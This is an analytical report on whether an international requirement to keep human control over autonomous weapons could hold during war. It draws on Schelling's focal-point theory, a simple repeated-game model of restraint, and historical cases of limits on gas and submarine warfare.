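# Whether human control over weapons is a clear enough line to hold in war

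## The question and the terms it needs

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have had such weapons for decades, mostly as last-ditch defences on warships. Cheaper and more mobile ones are now appearing in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Since 2014 states have discussed what rules these weapons need under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Much of the discussion centres on the idea that people should stay in control of the use of force. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave its expert group two more years to work on an instrument, the Turkish outlet Anews reported, and left open whether it will be legally binding.

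This report is about whether an agreement between states to keep people in control of their weapons would still restrain two armies that are trying to destroy each other, when neither can look inside the other's software. Whether such control is desirable is a separate question. An old line of thought about limited war gives some reason to doubt that the agreement would hold. It says that enemies keep to limits that are simple and absolute, such as "no gas", but control over a weapon is a matter of degree.

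### What makes a weapon autonomous

Many discussions start from the definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs how the US armed forces develop and use autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that, once someone has activated them, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Engaging a target means applying force to it.

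The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same definition. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), once the weapon is activated, its sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or radar signals, and it strikes when these match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who launches the weapon therefore knows what kind of thing it should hit, but not which one, or exactly when and where.

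This definition excludes much of what newspapers call autonomous, such as a drone that steers itself to a tank its pilot has already chosen, or software that recommends targets to a headquarters. It also includes some very crude devices. The ICRC points out that a landmine selects and engages targets without any artificial intelligence, though the US directive excludes mines from its scope.

A familiar example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first installed on the USS Coral Sea in 1980. It shoots at missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15*, the gun by itself searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, and checks whether it has destroyed them. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at these targets from a magazine of 1,550, so a full load lasts about twenty seconds. Kunstmann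 (2025), in the Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems*, explains that a machine does all this because the threat may be seconds from impact and the response has to be faster than a human can react.

The ICRC's account of current practice suggests why Phalanx causes little alarm. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against things that are military by their nature, such as missiles and radars, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. The US directive requires special approval from senior officials for most autonomous weapons, but exempts supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attack by firing at equipment.

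The V2U is much harder to classify. It is a Russian loitering munition, a drone that flies over an area searching for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. Ukraine's defence intelligence directorate published details of it in June 2025 and said its key feature is the ability to search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). It mainly targets vehicles and heavy weapons. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, it flies up to 60 km behind the front and compares what it sees with stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. V2Us that the Ukrainians recovered in late 2025 no longer had the radio equipment an operator would need to control them, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully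 autonomous drones* (2026).

Part of the dispute about the V2U is over the facts. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Ukraine's analysis of wrecks, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) repeats that account with the caveat "if these reports are true". The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* discusses drones with machine vision in general, and argues that they cannot yet tell targets apart independently and still rely on people. A computer and a camera in a wreck show what a drone might have been able to do, but they are weaker evidence of how well it did it or what its crew told it to do.

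If the drone works as the directorate claims, how worrying that is depends heavily on what it targets. Armoured vehicles and howitzers look like little else on a battlefield, as Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes, so software can plausibly learn to recognise them. But both armies also rely on civilian vehicles for much of their transport. The same drone could look for tanks or vans, depending on the images stored in it.

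### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks unsupervised. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress, matches these to the Pentagon's terms: semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous. The match is not quite exact, because the Pentagon's directive counts a supervised weapon as autonomous too. Such a weapon still selects its own targets, even though an operator can stop it.

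These are closer to three ways of running a machine than three kinds of machine. The Phalanx gun has an automatic mode, in which it does everything, and a manual mode, in which the computer recommends firing and a sailor fires. According to an archived U.S. Navy fact file from 2004, the gun engages missiles and aircraft automatically but keeps a "man-in-the-loop" for small fast boats and helicopters. Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* that the land-based version, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as its operator prefers.

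The same is true of some newer drones. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius, made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out an entire mission by itself, so a person is involved only because someone chose to have one. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who still makes the final call on each attack, which would put a human *in* the loop.

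Even the boundary of "in the loop" is unclear. The US directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. In a case described by Just Security, aerial reconnaissance finds a tank formation, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The question is whether the swarm may then search the area for them one by one. If it may, the drones are looking for individual tanks that presumably belonged to the original group, and an outside observer would find this hard to distinguish from what Ukraine says the V2U does.

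### Bright lines, graded standards and what it means to hold

A bright line is a limit that a party either keeps or crosses. "No gas" is a bright line because firing even one small gas shell crosses it, whatever the excuse.

A graded standard requires enough of something that comes in degrees. Examples are "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive, the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", and "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in drafts in the UN expert group. Two honest observers can know everything about a strike and still disagree about whether it met such a standard.

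Human control can shrink along three dimensions. The first is the *engagement window*, the time and area within which a weapon may attack without a further human decision. For Phalanx, the window covers the air and water close to the ship and lasts as long as the crew leaves the gun in automatic mode. For a drone that searches far behind the front, the window is much larger. Sometimes the window is the main thing people still decide. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose what to hit but relied on a map that humans had drawn.

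The *target class* is the kind of object or person the weapon is allowed to attack. It can widen from incoming missiles to tanks, then to any vehicle, and then to people.

*Supervision* means what a person can see, and has time to stop, while the weapon operates. A lost radio link removes it. Having one operator watch thirty drones reduces it, as does an attack that lasts only two seconds, though in both cases an organisation chart would still show a human on the loop.

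Supervision, the window and the target class can offset one another. Supervision of Phalanx is weak in practice, since the crew may have only seconds to object, but the gun is tolerable because the window is small and the target class narrow. The ICRC wants new law to restrict all three by limiting the types of target and the duration and area of use, and by requiring effective supervision. It also reports a recent trend towards looser constraints on the window and the target class, that is, on where armed forces may use these weapons and against what.

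In this report, a limit holds if it still changes what armed forces do in a long war that is going badly. The test is whether a commander who is losing, and who could gain something by crossing the limit, refrains because of it. Signatures do not settle this, and neither does good conduct in peacetime or in a short war against a weak opponent, when armed forces lose little by showing restraint.

An expert cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian report from September 2026, expects operators to remain necessary for some time, partly because a drone that flies 200 km by itself may malfunction and endanger friendly troops or civilians. An army that keeps its operators only to protect its own soldiers from faulty software is being prudent, but its restraint does not count by this test, because it will presumably drop them when the software improves. A limit can still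 hold if a few units break it, as long as it leads the army as a whole to forgo attacks that it would like to make.

### The sceptical argument

The case for doubting that human control can hold goes as follows.

1. Limits between enemies rest on shared expectations. No police force stands over two armies at war. Each side holds back because it expects the other to hold back as well, and expects that its own breach would end the arrangement.
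2. Such expectations settle on conspicuous, all-or-nothing limits. Enemies who can barely communicate need a stopping place that both will pick out unprompted (a *focal point*), and "none" stands out in a way that "not too much" does not.
3. Human control over weapons comes in degrees. The window can be a minute or a day, the target class can take in one more type of vehicle, and an operator can watch one drone or several.
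4. War rewards each small reduction in human control. A little less of it tends to mean a faster shot, a drone that gets through, or fewer trained operators for the same number of attacks.

Therefore, a requirement to keep weapons under human control will stop limiting what armies do. This will happen in many small steps, possibly with no single moment when anyone could say that one side had broken the requirement.

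Premises 1 and 2 come from the theory of limited war, above all from the economist Thomas Schelling, and apply to any weapon, while premises 3 and 4 are specific to autonomous weapons. Radio jamming illustrates premise 4. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, so an army can let software fly the last stretch to a target the operator has already chosen. Salon describes a Ukrainian strike of this sort on a probable Russian tank in November 2025. The expert in UNN outlines a further step, in which the operator guides the drone to an area and leaves it to search for the target there. This small step saves drones that would otherwise be lost to jamming, but it means a person no longer chooses the individual target.

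The argument is only about durability. Someone could accept every premise and still believe that human control is the right thing to demand, or that a slowly weakening limit is better than none. The conclusion does not follow if one of the premises fails. If limits in war rest mainly on something other than expectations, such as inspection or the weapon's uselessness, it matters less whether human control makes a good focal point. And if some narrower rule about control turned out to be all-or-nothing, such as a rule that a person must approve every target, premise 3 would not apply to it, although premise 4 might still count against it.

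Each premise needs evidence of its own. The examination takes them in turn, starting with why enemies keep to any limit at all.

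## Why enemies can keep to a clear line

If limits in war rest on what each side expects of the other, enemies who often cannot talk have to guess each other's intentions. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) thought that people can make such guesses surprisingly well. His first example is a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store.

The wife cannot just predict where her husband is likely to go, because he will go wherever he expects her to look. They need a focal point, a place so obvious that each can count on the other to think of it. The lost-and-found counter would work if the store has only one.

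Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on a few dozen people. He asked them to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner they could not talk to, and 36 chose heads while only 6 chose tails. In another puzzle they had to meet someone in New York City without knowing where or when. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. (The sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, which Schelling admitted might explain the station.)

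In the puzzle closest to war, two opposing commanders each want as much territory as they can get without fighting. Each must send his troops to a line on the map without knowing which line the other has chosen. The armies clash if the lines overlap or leave a wide gap. The map showed several roads but only one river. Of the 22 people who played one of the commanders, 14 drew their line exactly along the river. The 15 players on both sides who ignored it drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them would have avoided a clash.

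The river may well have given one commander the worse half of the land, but he had no way to propose a better line, and any line he preferred would probably have meant a fight. Schelling called his sample unscientific, and nobody in it risked losing a war. The results show that people can agree without communicating when they badly want to, but they are weak evidence of how often governments will.

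The river also helps explain why a difference of degree makes a poor stopping place. Anyone who stops at a focal point can at least ask, "If not here, where?" The enemy can expect an army that falls back to the river to make a stand there. If the army falls back another mile, the enemy will probably keep pushing, because nothing distinguishes that mile from the next. Schelling gives the same account of haggling. Someone who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can stop there, but if he comes down to 49, the other side will assume he will keep sliding.

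### "Some gas" and "no gas"

Schelling's main example from war is that the major powers generally did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. He points out that they could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and that some of these rules might have been more sensible or fairer to both sides. But "no gas" leaves no details to work out, while "some gas" would require two enemies who cannot confer to reach the same answers separately about how much, where and in what circumstances. They may also get only one attempt, since a failed first try could persuade both of them that no limit will work.

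From this Schelling concludes that the terms of a tacit agreement have to differ in kind from the alternatives. In the French war in Indochina, for instance, the United States gave the French equipment but no troops. If it had joined in from the air, he thought, the Chinese and Russians could still have recognised staying off the ground as a limit. They could not have recognised a limit of "some aircraft" or "some troops", because they could not have inferred from the first thousand soldiers that there would not be a second thousand.

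Schelling (1966), in *Arms and Influence*, applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. In the chapter on limited war, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length, he asks why an army that may use ten nuclear weapons should not use eleven. If it may bomb airfields, it will soon find a bridge that seems nearly as good a target.

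The line does not have to follow an important physical difference. Schelling accepted that a small nuclear bomb might do no more damage than an equivalent weight of ordinary explosive, but he thought the distinction mattered because everybody knows it and expects everybody else to react to it. In the earlier book, he suggested a way to check which limits work this way. Several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize only if all their answers match. He predicted that anyone who wrote an elaborate rule would match few others or none. This was a thought experiment, and he reported no results.

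Since such a line consists of expectations, people can also weaken it. Schelling thought that a government wishing to weaken the nuclear distinction could start by using nuclear explosives to move earth on construction projects. He also warned that the main inhibition might disappear the first time anyone used a nuclear weapon in a limited war. A clear line can fail after a single violation because, once an army has crossed it, there may be no other obvious place to stop.

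### Four questions to ask of any limit

Schelling's discussion suggests four questions about a limit, though he never drew them up as a checklist. Is the limit discrete? Can the enemy see when it is crossed? Do both sides recognise the same line? Is it bearable to keep in war?

A discrete limit is a bright line. Schelling's neatest example is the Formosa Strait, which separated the Chinese Communists from the Nationalists. On land an army can always advance a little further, but it either crosses the water or does not. This makes violations easy to spot. Schelling insists that it also makes any breach a dramatic act that endangers the whole arrangement, and both sides know this beforehand. An army that exercises somewhat less control over its weapons than it did last month puts much less at stake.

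A discrete limit, one that is either kept or broken, can still be invisible to the enemy. If an army promised never to read the letters of captured soldiers, the enemy would have no way of knowing whether it kept the promise. A change can also be easy to observe without having a clear threshold. Everyone can hear an artillery barrage grow heavier, but no particular shell makes it too heavy.

Enemies need to be able to see when a limit is kept, as well as when it is broken. Myerson (2007), in *Force and Restraint in Strategic Deterrence*, argues that threats of punishment are useless unless the adversary also believes that good behaviour will earn it better treatment. The threat of retaliation gives an army no reason to keep a limit if it expects retaliation either way. An army could easily come to expect this if the enemy cannot inspect its weapons' software, because the enemy may suspect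 that a machine chose the target when a person did.

In his chapter on surprise attack, Schelling notes that it is very hard to design a radar that always catches an enemy who is trying to hide. It may be a good deal easier to design one that lets an enemy prove his innocence when he wants to, since he will fly in front of it on purpose. Two armies that both wanted to keep a limit could therefore perhaps make it more visible than it would otherwise be, but only if they were willing to reveal something about how they fight.

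A line can be clear to one side without the other recognising it. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that even a major nuclear war might spare cities, but official Soviet statements held that no nuclear war could be limited. In the extracts on Isegoria, Schelling doubted that Soviet leaders necessarily believed this, and thought they might quickly change their minds after the first few explosions. But the possibility that an enemy will accept a limit during the war is a weak reason to spare its cities.

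The two sides do not need to agree on the line in advance. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two players must choose the same letter, and one proposes "R" before the referee cuts off communication. Of the 17 people who played, 13 chose R, including eight of the nine who received the proposal, even though a different letter would have earned them more. R was the only proposal anyone had heard. So one government may be able to establish a line by announcing it clearly and acting on it, as long as nobody proposes a rival one.

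Whether a limit is bearable is the hardest question for commanders. Schelling wrote that one or both sides may have to accept a limited defeat rather than be the first to break the rules. In his 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence*, he lists wars in which a country had nuclear weapons and did not use them, and singles out the war the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. That war is a good example of an army keeping a limit while losing, but a weaker example of sacrifice. A limit is only really under strain when crossing it would help, and it is unclear what nuclear weapons would have achieved against guerrillas scattered across mountains.

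### When restraint pays

Game theorists study restraint between rivals with no court above them by assuming that they meet repeatedly. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) describes a game in which each of two players is either friendly or aggressive. Both get 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, so both get 20. If they expect to keep playing, each can be friendly until someone is aggressive, and aggressive from then on. This keeps both friendly if each values a payoff in the next round at more than two-thirds of the same payoff now.

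In Myerson's game, each player always learns what the other did. Armies often do not, so the following example allows for breaches that the enemy does not detect. The example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented.

Let each round be a month. An army gets *R* in a month when both sides keep the limit, *T* when it cheats and the enemy does not, and *P* after both have given up on the limit, with *T* > *R* > *P*. The enemy sees a breach with probability *q*. The army values a gain next month at *d* times the same gain this month, where *d* is between 0 and 1 and is lower if the army is impatient or expects the war to end soon. Suppose that a breach the enemy sees ends restraint for good, and that there are no false alarms.

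Cheating once brings the army an extra *T* − *R* this month. With probability *q* it also costs *R* − *P* in every later month. The army weights those months by *d*, *d*², *d*³ and so on, which add up to *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint therefore pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*dq*/(1 − *d*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *P*)

Suppose an army gains 1 by cheating and loses 2 a month if the arrangement ends. If the enemy sees every breach, *d* has to be at least 0.33, so even a rather short-sighted army will keep the limit. If the enemy sees one breach in five, *d* has to be at least 0.71. If it sees one in twenty, *d* has to be at least 0.91, which means the army must care about next month almost as much as this one.

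An army that is losing has more reason to break the limit, because a breach that might save the front is worth more and the future counts for less. If the gain from cheating rises from 1 to 4, the threshold for *d* rises from 0.33 to 0.67, even when the enemy sees everything. An army that gives itself an even chance of still being in the field next month, and cares about nothing beyond the war, has a *d* of at most 0.5. It would have kept the limit when the gain was 1 but will break it when the gain is 4.

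The formula shows that the two armies can exercise restraint, not that they will. Myerson points out that constant aggression is also an equilibrium of these games, because if each player expects the other to be aggressive, neither gains by being friendly alone. Something has to lead both to expect the better outcome, and Schelling's focal points do this. An army must also know which act would end the arrangement before it can be afraid of committing that act.

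False alarms would also shorten restraint. If the enemy mistook an incident for a breach in one month out of a hundred, restraint would last a hundred months on average. If it happened in one month out of five, restraint would last five months. Sensible armies would therefore let doubtful incidents pass, but they would then miss some real breaches, which has the same effect as lowering *q*. This is presumably a bigger problem for a graded standard than for a bright line, because a graded standard makes more incidents doubtful.

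### Cutting a breach into slices

So far we have assumed that the army must break the limit all at once or not at all, but it may prefer to break it a little at a time. According to *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021), the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed in the 1940s to have disposed of his rivals by getting them to cut off one part of their own party after another, like slices of salami.

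In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling compares wearing down an opponent's commitment to what a child does when his parents tell him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, which puts no more of him in it than before, and then starts to wade. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. A state can do the same wherever no sharp line separates small violations from large ones. It starts with something too minor to provoke a reaction and never takes a step big enough to require one.

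In the same model, dividing a breach into small steps helps an army only if it reduces the chance of being seen by more than it reduces the gain. Suppose the army takes ten steps, each of which gains 0.1 instead of 1, and that, as before, restraint ends for good if the enemy sees any of them. If the enemy sees each step with a probability of 0.1, the threshold for *d* is 0.33, the same as for a single open breach, because the risk and the gain have fallen in the same proportion. If the probability is only 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.71.

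The difference grows over the whole series. If the enemy has a one in ten chance of seeing each step, independently of the others, an army that takes all ten steps has about a 65 per cent chance of being caught at least once. If the chance of seeing each step is one in fifty, the army's chance of being caught falls to about 18 per cent.

The enemy has to treat a step as a breach as well as see it. Few governments would abandon a useful arrangement over one small step, and the army taking the steps knows this. Schelling observes that most commitments have some threshold below which they do not operate, and that even the threshold is usually unclear. So *q* is the chance that the enemy notices a step multiplied by the chance that it responds. Under a "no gas" rule, the first gas shell is a breach, and a government that overlooks it knows that it is overlooking a breach. With a graded standard,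 the enemy may see every step and still find none that clearly counts as one.

Slicing sometimes fails. Schelling's remedy for a commitment with unclear limits is to be unreasonable occasionally and react to something other governments would have let pass. He compares this to placing booby traps at random when reliable tripwires are unavailable. An enemy that notices half of the steps and responds to one in five of those responds to only a tenth of all steps, but in this example that is enough to make slicing pointless. However, a violent reaction to a trivial act can itself look like a breach, and the other side may respond to it as one.

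Human control over weapons can change in many small steps, through changes to the engagement window, the target class or the level of supervision. The visibility of these steps will matter more than their small size.

### What the theory leaves out

Focal points explain where a limit will settle but, as Schelling concedes, not why anyone would want one. He says his analysis gives a better idea of where to look for the terms of an agreement, but does not judge how likely enemies are to reach one. He considers the restraint that enemies actually showed over gas and in Korea better evidence that war can have limits than anything in his theory.

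The model represents the wish for a limit by assuming that *R* is larger than *P*, which means that both sides prefer a war in which everyone keeps the limit to one in which nobody does. If either side would rather fight without the limit, making it clearer will not help. This could happen with autonomous weapons, since an army running short of soldiers may prefer a war in which both sides let their drones find and attack targets without human control. Clarity is therefore at most one of the conditions for a lasting limit. That is enough for the sceptical argument, which holds that a vague limit will fail and allows that many clear ones may fail too.

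Another objection is that one side may hold back regardless of what the enemy expects. An army may spare civilians or prisoners because the law requires it, because its officers think atrocities ruin discipline, or because it will have to govern the place afterwards. Schelling acknowledges such cases in the extracts on Isegoria, but says he has mainly been discussing wars in which each side holds back partly for fear of what the other could still do, rather than wars limited by humanitarian scruples or by one side's lack of interest.

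He also suspected that much apparent virtue was really reciprocity. Countries that fought each other in the Second World War largely observed the Geneva conventions on matters such as the treatment of prisoners. He found moral obligation an implausible explanation, given who some of the governments were, and thought they must have complied to receive the same treatment. He inferred this from the character of the regimes, not from their records, and some armies may have behaved well for other reasons.

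When restraint is unilateral, it matters much less whether the enemy can see a crossing or recognises the line. The other two of the four questions still apply. An army has to find its own restraint bearable when it is losing, and a discrete rule is easier to enforce on its own commanders, a benefit Schelling mentions in passing. A general can more easily tell whether a battery has fired gas than whether a drone unit exercised appropriate judgment, particularly if the unit is winning.

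The Geneva conventions are a more awkward problem for the sceptical argument because they were detailed. They laid down how to declare an open city and how to mark the roof of a hospital, and nobody would have arrived at those rules by silent guesswork. Schelling explains that governments had worked them out beforehand. Tacit bargaining leaves little room for detail, but he says diplomats with enough time and enough lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. The states that meet under the CCW can negotiate openly and have had years to do so.

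So a rule on human control can work without being as simple as "no gas". A treaty could replace "appropriate" with a number and allow a weapon to search for targets for, say, thirty minutes. This would be arbitrary, but so was the 38th parallel, which Schelling thought a powerful focus for the stalemate in Korea because it was on everybody's map. A time limit would be harder to check, however, because soldiers on either side of a parallel can see roughly where the other army is, but the people a drone attacks can't see how long it has been searching.

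## Whether clarity explains which weapons limits held

The second premise claims that enemies keep to all-or-nothing limits more readily than to limits of degree. If so, clear limits should have lasted longer than vague ones in past wars. Gas is the natural case to start with because Schelling based so much of his argument on it.

### Gas in the Second World War

Britain, France and Germany publicly pledged not to use gas in the Second World War. They had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but none of them trusted it enough to disarm. Germany developed nerve agents, which the Allies lacked. The Americans shipped mustard gas to the Italian port of Bari in case they needed to retaliate, and in December 1943 a German air raid sank the ship carrying it and released the gas into the harbour. The political scientist James Morrow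 notes in *Order within Anarchy* that Eisenhower tried to keep the accident secret. Six months later, neither side used gas on the crowded beaches of Normandy.

The restraint held only between certain enemies. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although it had ratified the Protocol. Japan, which had not ratified it, used gas repeatedly in China. Morrow also lists a German use against the Soviet Union among the war's rare exceptions. The rule against gas was as clear in Ethiopia as in Normandy, so its clarity cannot explain why it failed in one place and held in the other.

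Fear of retaliation explains the difference better, since neither Ethiopia nor China could reply in kind. In the extracts on Isegoria, Schelling himself says that the Protocol does not explain why the European powers held back. It gave them an agreement they could choose to keep, and the threat of retaliation enforced it. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War* finds the same pattern in the Middle East. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s against royalist forces that had none, but neither side used it in the 1973 war between the Arab states and Israel, which had nuclear weapons.

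Retaliation does not explain everything either. On Iwo Jima in early 1945, American marines fought Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective, and Japan had almost no way of gassing Americans at home. American planners proposed using it, but Roosevelt refused. A few weeks later, Hitler had nerve gas and very little left to lose, but still didn't use it. Some of his advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too, so he may have feared retaliation even then. Roosevelt's refusal looks more like revulsion at the weapon, or worry about how using it would affect America's reputation.

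Another explanation is that the armies were not ready for gas warfare. The German army depended on horses, which are hard to protect from gas, and Britain had small stocks in 1939. This may explain why neither side used gas in the first years of the war, but by 1944 both had plenty. Churchill argued for using it that summer, and his military advisers talked him out of it, partly because the Germans would retaliate.

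Gas may also have been a poor weapon. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, points out that it caused well under 1 per cent of battle deaths in the First World War and that killing one man took more than a ton of it on average. On the Western Front only 2 or 3 per cent of those gassed died. Deaths are an incomplete measure, because gas also forces soldiers into masks and off ground they would otherwise hold. But if commanders expected little from gas, they gave up little by observing the ban, and the ban's survival is weak evidence that a clear limit can hold under strain. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, observes that machine guns, tanks, aircraft and submarines all became standard equipment after the First World War, whereas armies used gas in only a few of the roughly 200 wars that followed. Stigma, uselessness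 or a good focal point could each explain that contrast, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

The rule's simplicity probably helped in Europe because both sides already wanted restraint. It did not restrain a side that had no reason to hold back, as in Ethiopia.

### The edge of "no gas"

The line against gas was never quite as clear as Schelling made it sound. In 1899 several governments agreed at The Hague not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French trenches. Because the agreement's precise wording covered only projectiles, Germany could claim to have kept it. Germany could also point to earlier French gas shells. Morrow discusses the German defence as an example of a self-interested reading of the law.

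The Geneva Protocol used broader wording but left it unclear whether tear gas was banned. The English text prohibits "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", while the French has "similar" in place of "other". The United States, which had signed but not ratified the Protocol, held that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides and used both in Vietnam.

In March 1965 reporters revealed that South Vietnamese troops were using American tear gas. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said it was for riot-like situations, such as guerrillas hiding behind civilians, and that he did not expect it to be used in ordinary military operations. By the end of the year, American troops were using a tear gas called CS to clear tunnels and bunkers. Later they fired it from artillery and dropped it from helicopters, sometimes to drive soldiers out of cover so that shells and bombs could kill them. The herbicide programme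 grew similarly. President Kennedy approved it in 1961 as a small, closely controlled operation that would begin by clearing vegetation along roads. By 1971 American aircraft had sprayed nearly 20 million gallons on forests and crops.

The use of gas in Vietnam expanded much as the sceptical argument predicts. Each new use resembled the last, and once gas was acceptable for flushing guerrillas out of a crowd, it was hard to say why it should be unacceptable for flushing them out of a tunnel. But the United States did not go on to use mustard gas or nerve gas there. It seems to have stopped at another line, between gas that irritates and gas that kills, which was conspicuous enough to serve as a limit.

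The United States then partly retreated. In 1975 it ratified the Protocol, and President Ford issued an executive order renouncing the first use of herbicides and riot-control agents in war, with some exceptions. Forces could still use herbicides to clear vegetation around their bases. With the president's approval, they could also use tear gas "in defensive military modes to save lives", for example to control rioting prisoners, to rescue downed aircrew or against attackers using civilians as a screen. That last exception is very close to the use Rusk had described ten years earlier.

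The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 was meant to settle the matter, but it only narrowed the uncertainty. It allows riot-control agents for law enforcement and prohibits them "as a method of warfare", a phrase it does not define. The US Senate made keeping Ford's order a condition of its consent to the treaty, reasoning that using tear gas to rescue a pilot is not a method of warfare.

The use of CS, a riot-control gas, in the war in Ukraine falls well inside the prohibition. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2024), which administers the convention, reported that two laboratories working separately for it had found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. This was the first time riot-control gas had been confirmed in an area of active fighting there, according to The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Banned Gas Found in Ukraine Samples*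 (2024). The OPCW (2025) announced a second finding in February 2025 and a third that June, when the samples included the wreck of a small drone with traces of CS on its frame.

Ukraine (2026) claims to have documented more than 12,500 incidents involving Russian chemical munitions since the full-scale invasion began. It says that drones often drop chemical grenades to force soldiers out of their positions. American forces used riot-control agents in Vietnam partly for the same purpose. The total comes from one side in the war, and the OPCW has tested samples from only a handful of incidents. According to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank that wanted Russia kept out of the OPCW's leadership, Russia denies using chemical weapons and told the OPCW that the investigation showed only Ukrainian use of riot-control agents.

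The laboratories could not settle who was right. The OPCW's task was to establish whether the grenades were at the front, not where they came from, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. Ukraine (2025) later asked for a mechanism that could identify those responsible. Other governments have still drawn their own conclusions. In December 2023 they kept Russia off the OPCW's Executive Council for the first time, and they have since done so for a third time in a row, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. Ukrinform, a Ukrainian state agency, also reports a military count of nearly 400 uses of chemical munitions in a single month. If that count is roughly correct, losing the seat has done little to deter Russia.

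It is less certain whether the core of the ban has held in Ukraine. The Moscow Times also reports accusations that Russia has used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The OPCW's findings concern CS, whose use would be a breach at the edge of the ban.

The core has plainly failed elsewhere. ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), from a military history blog, describes Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s, mainly against Iran, as the largest since the First World War, and counts Syria's civil war as the other large case. Iraq reportedly tried tear gas on Iranian troops in 1982, a year before it used mustard gas, and tear gas also came before chlorine in 1914 and 1915. But the use of tear gas may not have led to the use of deadlier gases, since a government prepared to use mustard gas might well try something milder first and would have used mustard gas anyway.

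### Submarines, cities and gas

In *Which norms matter?*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1997) tested more directly whether clarity explains which limits held. Between the world wars, governments accepted limits on submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities, and the use of gas. Legro asked why only the limit on gas survived the Second World War.

He rated each rule on three qualities. *Specificity* was how simple and clear the governments themselves considered the prohibition. *Durability* was how long it had been in force and how well it had survived earlier violations, and *concordance* was how widely states affirmed it in treaties and diplomacy. If the rules themselves produced restraint, the ones that scored well should have held best.

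The submarine rule is a problem for this theory because it was about as clear as an instruction to a captain can be, and it still failed. A protocol of 1936, which Germany accepted, barred a submarine from sinking a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Germany announced in 1939 that it would follow the rules, but its navy then dropped them piece by piece. Within weeks captains could sink ships that used their radios, then ships sailing without lights, and by mid-October nearly any enemy merchant ship. Britain made this easier by arming its merchant ships and telling them to report submarines by radio, which made them look less and less like civilian ships. The United States abandoned the rule all at once, ordering unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

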